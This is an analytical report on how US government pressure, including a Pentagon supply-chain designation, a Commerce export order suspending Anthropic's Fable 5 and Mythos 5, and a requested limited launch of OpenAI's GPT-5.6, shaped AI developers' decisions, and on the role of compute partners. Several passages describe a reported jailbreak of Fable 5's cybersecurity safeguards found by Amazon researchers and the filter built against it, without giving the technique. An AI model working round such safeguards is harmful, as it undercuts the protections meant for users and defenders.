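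The refusal may also have attracted customers and employees who admired it. That benefit is as hard to measure as the losses, and the revenue figures combine the two. But the figures do show that customers outside defence did not leave in large numbers, which was the worst outcome the company might have feared in March.

The dispute did not put investors off either. On November 19 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The sum was about 400 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract, and buyers knew about the dispute from the prospectus. The shares fell sharply the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but they had already begun to fall on the first day.

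### Contract or penalty?

A company that cared only about money would probably have given in. Removing two clauses from a contract would have cost Anthropic almost nothing directly, and refusing put the contract and much else at risk. Anthropic's refusal is therefore good evidence that it cared about the two limits for their own sake, or expected giving in to damage its reputation with customers and staff. The refusal is also what one would expect on the shared-aim view when officials request something that does not make a model safer.

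The contract gave the government little leverage over a company of this size. Officials threatened Anthropic's business with other customers rather than just cancelling the contract and waiting, which suggests they didn't expect its loss to change the company's mind. Lin found that they wanted "to make a public example" of the company for its arrogance. Every other developer that sells to defence contractors could see that it might face the same treatment.

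A hypothetical calculation shows how much more the wider penalties could cost. Suppose a developer with a run rate of $14 billion earns 1% of its revenue from government agencies and 30% from companies that also hold defence contracts, and those companies use a tenth of what they buy for defence work.

| Invented penalty | Share of revenue lost | Loss over a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies cancel their contracts | 1% | $140m |
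| Contractors must also stop using the model in defence work | 4% | $560m |
| Contractors must stop all business with the developer | 31% | $4.34bn |

In this example, the broad ban costs the developer 31 times as much as the cancelled contracts. The government's leverage comes almost entirely from its power over the developer's other customers.

If the broad ban lasted only 34 days, the time it took for Lin's injunction to take effect, the developer would lose about $400 million instead of $4.34 billion, assuming its customers came back. The San Francisco court removed the penalty that affected ordinary commercial customers, while the D.C. Circuit kept the one on defence work. For a developer like Anthropic, the remaining penalty is much less frightening than the one Hegseth first announced.

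But a company deciding whether to refuse cannot count on such quick relief, and nervous customers may leave even if it comes. Financial institutions hesitated in March even though many of them had no defence work to lose. The government can therefore cost a company some business just by announcing a ban.

Companies that rely more on public money have a stronger reason to comply. A start-up with annual revenue of $500 million would find it very hard to give up a contract that paid $200 million a year. SpaceX's dependence on government agencies gives xAI a reason to avoid a dispute even if officials threaten only the government's own purchases. For Anthropic and OpenAI, federal contracts alone are too small to explain why they would accept a costly request to delay or limit a model, but a threat to their sales to other customers could explain it.

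## June 2026: one company refuses a request and another accepts

In June 2026 officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model that the public was already using, and less than two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one that was almost ready. Anthropic refused, and the same day the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the model. OpenAI agreed. Complying with either request could hurt a company far more than a test would, so the two answers are better evidence of motive than a testing agreement is.

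### What the government knew before the launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the president signed his executive order. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It therefore gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who would use it for defence. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests along with many harmless ones. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

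Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that officials had not objected. Another person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved the deployment.

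Both of these people were on Anthropic's side, and a lack of objection is not approval. Even so, Anthropic had granted pre-release access and still lost its product three days after launch. Other companies could conclude that a test offers little protection, which would make fear a weaker reason to agree to one.

### The day of the order

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a compute partner, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Much of what is known about the next day comes from unnamed people on the two sides:

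| June 12, Eastern time | What happened | Who gave this account |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official, to Axios |
| 1 p.m. | The government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter | Anthropic |
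| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Reports conflict about whether the 90-minute deadline came with the Commerce letter. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says it did, and Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* implies the same. Axios' version is more specific and fits the other times better, because Fable stayed online for more than four hours after the letter arrived. If Axios is right, Anthropic let an informal deadline pass at 2:30 p.m. and then obeyed a formal order that evening.

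The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company said nobody had told it of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). That is hard to reconcile with hours of talks early in the day, unless officials first discussed the bypass without calling it a national security threat.

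### Two accounts of the refusal

David Sacks gave the government's side in a post on X on June 13. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) pointed out that he had already left the administration. He may therefore have been repeating what officials told him. In Nolan's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly imposed the export control after Amodei refused. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

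He also thought the danger was serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A serving official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in a comment to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly warned Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

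Anthropic's statement that evening did not mention any earlier request to withdraw the model. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

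Though they differ in tone, these accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that officials wanted the model fixed or withdrawn and Amodei kept it online because he thought the problem was small. The accounts differ on how dangerous the bypass was and whether Anthropic had enough time and information to judge it.

Most of the public evidence about the danger favours Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could reproduce the reported results. Its first statement did not mention that Fable had also shown, in one case, how someone could exploit a flaw. The company disclosed this on June 30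 and said that every model it tested could do the same.

Officials may have had information that outsiders did not. Nolan cited a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Anthropic's refusal fits more than one motive. A company that judged requests by whether they made a model safer would refuse if it thought the danger was trivial. A company interested only in money would also hesitate to withdraw its best product, especially if it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The refusal is harder to explain if the company gives way whenever officials are displeased. But Anthropic may have misjudged the risk of refusing. Officials had tested the model without objecting, and ten days earlier the president had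 signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the ban as a reversal of that position.

### What an "is informed" letter does

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but an "is informed" letter lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never applied one so broadly.

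The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes that wording from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The restriction therefore covered engineers from allied countries who worked in Anthropic's own offices, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

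Lutnick reportedly relied on two provisions. The regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 restricts exports for military-intelligence use by a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The statute 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation concerns users from particular countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable made possible.

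A deeper legal problem is that Fable is hosted software. The model stays on servers, and customers send it text and get text back. Under export law, if an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the United States, this counts as an export to the colleague's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the rule applies only if the company releases the technology or code, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights, architecture or code.

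BIS's earlier positions make this harder for the government. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release of it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source code.

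Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use. Rozenshtein observed that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

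Some lawyers saw a better case for the order. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless argued that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model, with its civilian and military uses, is exactly the kind of product they exist to govern. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. He suggested that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks.

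The government could also point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Distillation transfers some of the model's capability abroad, so the comparison with harmless remote software is imperfect. But the same argument would apply to object code, which the rules leave out even though people can reverse-engineer it.

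A Biden-era rule would have provided a clearer legal route by putting model weights on the list of controlled technologies, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Even that rule would have applied more clearly to Anthropic's employees than to its customers, since only employees could handle the weights.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also questioned the procedure. In a June 18 letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the emerging-technology statute requires. They also asked whether officials had sought a voluntary fix first and whether they had given Anthropic the facts behind their concern.

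BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied acting on a phone call and said CAISI's side of the Commerce Department had assessed the risk. His answer describes how the bureau normally issues such letters, but it does not settle whether the statute Lutnick cited required a fuller process.

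Representative Ami Bera then asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. An official with power over exports had thus told Congress, on the record, that companies might face limits on distributing their models if they declined to use a voluntary framework.

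Kessler's testimony is much stronger evidence for the dependence view than the remarks of unnamed insiders. He spoke after OpenAI had decided, so his testimony cannot have influenced the decision, but he confirmed that a developer would have been right to treat Anthropic's punishment as a precedent.

### Why Anthropic obeyed and did not sue

Anthropic refused the request and obeyed the order on the same day because defying the order was much riskier. Refusing the request that afternoon carried some chance of a sanction. By evening the sanction was in place, and defying it could have led to criminal charges. Under the decision rule set out earlier, with *p* close to one and *L* including prosecution, almost no amount of revenue from Fable could justify keeping foreign users connected.

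Although the order applied only to foreigners, Anthropic cut off everyone, saying it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customers would have had the same difficulty. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a business could breach the controls if its internal software sent requests to Fable on behalf of foreign employees or contractors. The order therefore had the effect of a recall, though Anthropic's other models stayed available.

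Anthropic had not gone to court by June 17, according to Gizmodo. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable's answers were informational material that the government could not restrict in this way. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic considered suing.

The Pentagon case suggests why Anthropic may have preferred to negotiate. The injunction in that case took effect 24 days after Anthropic sued. At that pace, a suit filed on Monday, June 15 would have brought relief on July 9, whereas negotiation restored Fable on July 1. The D.C. Circuit had also refused to suspend one of the Pentagon's designations, so Anthropic could not be confident of winning.

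Suing could also have made the talks harder, and Anthropic had reason to think they would succeed. It had publicly called the order a misunderstanding, and Rozenshtein reported that both sides wanted a quick settlement. The administration also worried that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. Hold-up theory would predict this mutual dependence, which probably helped shorten the ban.

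### How the ban ended

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and then met officials almost every day. On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) notes that he did not extend this permission to Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but officials could approve its few users by name, which they could not do for the general public.

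Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also rejected more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic still maintained that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous, so its decision to make the product slightly worse for customers is hard to explain without the ban. The company said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

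Anthropic also promised the government several things:

- Earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- Technical staff to work beside government testers
- A significant share of computing power for government testing and research
- Prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its reports on how people misuse its models

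The timing suggests that the ban helped officials obtain more than they had before, though a company that shared the government's aim might have offered all of it without pressure. Some of the commitments continued existing work, and Anthropic had been asking for mandatory testing before the dispute began. Officials may also have wanted more than they got, since none of the published commitments requires Anthropic to withdraw a model whenever they ask.

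Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick described it on X as the end of a process to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the ban on Fable. In the last week of June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to Axios' source, officials intervened because the model had capabilities similar to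 Mythos's.

Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24, twelve days after signing the order against Anthropic. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying The Information, reports that he warned Altman not to release it without approval. Both accounts come from unnamed sources and could describe the same conversation. Even in Axios' milder account, a cabinet member who had just taken a competitor's product off the market was telling OpenAI's chief executive that he wanted the model to have government approval.

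The limited preview began that Friday, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the ban on Mythos 5. Partners could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's developer interface and its programming tool Codex, but not in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials responded. In a memo to staff reported by The Information, Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer".

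OpenAI accepted the request but was openly unhappy about it. Altman opened a post about the limited launch with "Bad news", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, companies and people defending computer systems. OpenAI agreed to the request because it considered doing so the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

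OpenAI said it accepted the limit because doing so would get GPT-5.6 to the public sooner than refusing, which implies that it expected refusal to cause a longer delay. It did not claim that the limit would make the model safer, and it argued that the restriction harmed some of the people who protect others from attacks. CNN's Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, similarly reports that OpenAI saw the limit as a path to a public launch when no real federal framework existed.

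Safety may still have played some part. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned to have people spend two more weeks attacking the model before a general launch. But Altman said the company had been ready to launch more widely on June 26, and it had concluded that GPT-5.6 fell below its threshold for critical cyber danger.

On July 7, after more CAISI testing and meetings with OpenAI's experts in Washington, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the model on July 9. A White House official disputed that there had been any clearance, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that such decisions rest entirely with the companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. That may accurately describe the law, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement a week earlier that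 the government had approved Fable.

### What the comparison can support

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Released when officials intervened? | Yes, Fable to the public and Mythos to a few partners | No |
| Request or order? | A request, which Anthropic refused, and then an order | A request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Time lost | 18 days under the controls | 13 days from limited to general release |
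| Who went without the model? | All users at first; some Mythos partners returned on June 26 | Everyone outside the approved group, though nobody lost access they already had |
| Public objection | Called the order unjustified and contrary to fair process | Called the limit bad news and opposed making it permanent |
| How it ended | A new filter, new commitments and a decision by Commerce | More government testing, then a general launch |

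Fable's ban lasted as long as it took to agree on a fix, and nobody knows how long GPT-5.6 would have been delayed if OpenAI had refused. It is therefore unclear whether cooperating saved OpenAI five days.

If a limited release loses 80% of a new model's revenue, as in the earlier invented example, OpenAI's 13 days would cost it as much as 10.4 days of full sales, compared with 18 for a ban like Anthropic's. A company that counted only those losses should accept if refusing raises the chance of a ban by more than about 58 percentage points. That is a high threshold, but Lutnick had just used this power against a competitor and was now asking about OpenAI's model. The threshold would be lower if OpenAI also feared for other parts of its business or valued the administration's goodwill.

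The two companies were in different positions, however. Fable already had users, and withdrawing it at short notice would disrupt their work, whereas OpenAI only had to disappoint people who were waiting for its model. Anthropic had perhaps a day to evaluate a disputed report, while OpenAI had been showing its model to officials for some time. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, which had no comparable example to learn from because nobody had used export controls against a frontier model before.

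The two companies also had different relations with the government. Anthropic was suing it over the Pentagon's designation, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon in February. Sacks said that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the ban. The later request to OpenAI gives his claim some support, since officials also intervened against a company they were on better terms with. But they asked OpenAI to limit a launch and never had to decide whether to punish it, so the request does not show that they would have treated the two companies alike.

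The two outcomes suggest only that a warning backed by a recent punishment can be enough to make a large developer accept a costly limit it publicly opposes, even when no law requires it. They do not show that Anthropic tends to refuse government requests and OpenAI tends to comply. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the general public on its own initiative, so it might well have accepted a limited launch for Fable. OpenAI might have refused to pull a popular model from ChatGPT with 90 minutes' notice.

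### Who chose the first customers after July

OpenAI had hoped the arrangement would be temporary, but it soon seemed to be spreading. On July 17 CNBC reported that the White House would use Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI, to decide which organisations could use the most powerful models. Gold Eagle would cover Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing and OpenAI's partners in Daybreak, a similar programme.

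Accounts of that report differ on how far the plan had progressed. Constantin wrote that the administration was already dictating access, whereas Quartz (2026) wrote that it was "moving to take control" of these decisions. Quartz's wording is safer for Gold Eagle, since CNBC relied on unnamed sources and the White House disputed their account. But officials had already influenced partner lists without Gold Eagle. OpenAI had acknowledged sharing its customers' names with the government, and Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with officials on which Mythos partners could return.

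David Sacks had defended the ban on Fable, but he now thought the restrictions were going too far. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on the day of the CNBC report, and the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote. If customers can get similar capabilities from a Chinese model, limiting an American one prevents less harm. A developer then has less reason to accept the limit for the sake of safety, but as much reason as before to accept it out of fear of the government.

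OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon also began with restricted access in September. It is not publicly known whether officials asked for those restrictions, so neither launch can be counted as another accepted request. OpenAI, at least, had its own reason to restrict access at first, because it had classified Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities.

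## Whether compute partners pass government pressure on to developers

Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing their business would do it little direct harm. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its computing power, all have federal contracts.

Frontier developers need chips, data centres and electricity to train and run models, and many rent these from compute partners. A partner might drop a developer to protect its own federal business, or tell officials about a problem with the developer's model. Officials could also slow data centre construction directly, using the government's control over permits, power and chips.

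### Who supplies the computing power

Anthropic had to disclose its main arrangements before it sold shares to the public, so its position is the easiest to study:

| Anthropic's supplier | Size of the arrangement | The supplier's other known roles |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Investor, reseller, rival, federal contractor |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn, through April 2036 | Investor, reseller, rival, federal contractor |
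| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn, through May 2033 | Investor, reseller, rival, federal contractor |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Rival; its parent, SpaceX, is a federal contractor |
| Broadcom | $161.2bn of equipment leases | Lender |

The three cloud figures come from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure comes from *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times). Adding the figures up would be wrong because Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, whereas either side can end the SpaceXAI agreements early (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

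OpenAI also rents much of its capacity. By the end of 2025 it had agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, and $38 billion from Amazon. It therefore relies on two of the same federal contractors. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, and Meta builds much of the capacity it uses. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

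The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's Claude models through their customers' existing cloud accounts and keep a fee. Hindustan Times reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023. If the three companies stopped selling Claude, Anthropic could lose at least 48 times as much revenue as it would by losing every government customer, though some cloud customers would probably buy from it directly instead.

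The partners have little formal power over Anthropic's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the general voting power, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Amazon and Google could not vote Dario Amodei out over a dispute with the White House. To put pressure on Anthropic, they would have to use their position as suppliers and resellers.

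The minimum payments also increase Anthropic's losses when it can't sell a model. Suppose a model brings in $50 million a day and uses $20 million of computing power a day. An 18-day ban would cost the developer $540 million if it could stop paying for idle machines, but $900 million if it couldn't. Fixed payments make a launch delay more expensive too, so they give the government more leverage mostly when a request costs the developer little, as a test does.

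During a short ban, Anthropic could move some of the idle machines to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. A long ban would be more dangerous. The same article estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything, while revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic is relying on further growth to pay its bills, and a government that interrupts its sales threatens that growth.

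### What the cloud companies did about the contractor ban

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether the company's compute partners would keep working with it. In February, Hegseth barred Pentagon contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, as quoted in CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Taken literally, the ban would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

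Several observers thought Anthropic could not survive such a ban. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calling it "a death blow". Dean Ball wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. Defense One (2026) reported that Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress compared the ban to the death penalty because Anthropic relies on cloud providers to train its models and run its services.

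Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked them about the ban. They had reason to wait, since Hegseth had announced the ban in a social media post and nobody knew what the formal order would contain. According to Amodei in Fortune (2026), the designation that followed in March covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts.

By March 6, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Microsoft's lawyers had reviewed the designation first. In *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company understood that the order "does not preclude us" from working with Anthropic on nondefense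 projects.

Amazon also helped the Pentagon's suppliers move away from Anthropic's models. The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban* quotes a spokesperson for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), who said it was supporting customers with defence work "as they transition to alternatives running on AWS". Amazon could keep these customers even if Anthropic lost them. A cloud company that sells several developers' models therefore has less reason to fight for any one developer than the size of its investment in that developer suggests.

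The partners obeyed the formal order and ignored the broader threat. This took only modest courage, because each relied on a reading of the law that its lawyers could defend.

Microsoft took a bigger risk by opposing the Pentagon, a major customer, in court. In a brief dated March 10, Microsoft (2026) asked the San Francisco court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. The Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude but its contractors no time. Microsoft, which had built Claude into products it sold to the military, argued that contractors would have to search their products for Anthropic's technology and rebuild some of them immediately, which could disrupt the military's work.

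Microsoft also addressed the original disagreement in its brief, writing that AI should not conduct mass surveillance of Americans and that autonomous machines should not be able to start a war by themselves. These positions were close to the two limits Anthropic was defending. But Microsoft said the most important reason for a pause was to let the two sides negotiate. It wanted a settlement and did not ask the court to decide who was right.

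It also warned that working with Anthropic would bring new risks and costs even where the designation allowed it, because the government had called the company a threat to national security. Pressure could therefore reach a developer slowly, with a nervous partner asking for stricter contract terms or developing a second supplier without announcing that it was leaving.

The partners' investments suggest that they were not withdrawing their support from Anthropic. Zinner found in the prospectus that Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, the month of the designation, and that Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. Both also agreed to provide more money later.

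The conditions on that later money could pass on government pressure without anyone intending it. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google may delay funding tied to them. If an export ban cut Anthropic's revenue below a target, the company could lose access to financing just when it needed it. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, and its recent growth gives it plenty of room.

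Anthropic kept its two limits throughout the dispute, so any private pressure from its partners failed. But the court blocked the broad ban within weeks, and no partner had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have acted very differently if a court had upheld Hegseth's version of the ban.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Amazon's actions in June hurt Anthropic far more. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials himself, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, but did not name them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called a meeting of top White House officials. By the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department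 had barred foreigners from using the model.

It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Nolan cited a Politico report in which a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked the company for its opinion of the new model. Amazon's spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company did not share the details. This general statement is consistent with Politico's account but does not confirm that officials asked in this case.

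If officials did ask, Amazon behaved much like a developer that agrees to a test. The government was a large customer, and Amazon had little to gain by refusing. Its federal contracts may have made it more willing to answer, but a company without such contracts might have answered too.

Amazon also had a security reason to act. It hosts systems for many businesses and public bodies, which an attacker with a powerful hacking tool could target. Katie Moussouris, who read the report for Anthropic, thought the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders would. Even if she was right, Amazon may have believed the danger was real.

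Rivalry is a less convincing explanation. Amazon has its own AI models, but it also earns fees on the Claude models it sells and held about 9% of Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported in Hindustan Times in October. Helping a competing product at Claude's expense would have damaged Amazon's own investment. The five unnamed companies might have had stronger commercial motives, but nobody can judge that without knowing who they were.

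Amazon's researchers found the bypass with a series of prompts, which any skilled customer could have done because Fable was open to the public. Amazon's supplier relationship with Anthropic probably mattered because it made officials take the report seriously, as Sacks's reference to a trusted partner suggests. Officials would have found it easier to dismiss a warning from a competitor with no stake in Anthropic.

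Amazon's warning helped cause the withdrawal of both models and Anthropic's later concessions, but Anthropic gave way only to the Commerce Department's order. Officials might have acted without the warning, since other companies had also called and the government reportedly had its own suspicions about Chinese use of the bypass.

The information went from Amazon to the government, which then applied the pressure itself. Neither Axios nor Nolan reported that Amazon threatened to withhold computing power or stop selling Claude. If Amazon had, Anthropic might have withdrawn the model that afternoon.

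After such an episode, a developer might tell its partners less, but it can hardly hide a public model from its largest reseller. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business, though that warning concerned competition. Anthropic's later promise to report serious jailbreaks promptly may protect it better than withholding information from partners, because officials who have already heard about a problem from the developer are less likely to be alarmed by a call from someone else.

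### Permits, power and chips

The government can also affect developers by making data centres easier or harder to build. Electricity is the most pressing constraint on building them. On June 18 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

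The commission's orders could change how quickly a developer gets power and how much it pays for it, but they apply to every large user. A developer would face the same rules whether or not it let CAISI test its models, so the orders give it no reason to agree to a test.

In February, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, bring new power generation online and use less power at peak demand. The federal orders came four months later, so they cannot have caused these promises, though the company may have expected regulators to act. The promises had nothing to do with access to models.

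Some companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by building their own power stations. *How AI is powered* (2026), an analysis by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity of this kind. Owners of these power stations depend less on grid operators, but they need air pollution permits, which state agencies mostly issue. The federal government therefore has less control over a gas-powered data centre than over the export of a model, and a developer in a dispute with Washington may still get permits from a sympathetic state government.

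The Trump administration has mostly used its powers over permits and land to help the industry. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres and make federal land available for them. Officials could in theory withhold this help from a company they disliked. As with a newly trained model, the threat would be most serious once the company had spent its money, for example on a half-built site that still needed a permit.

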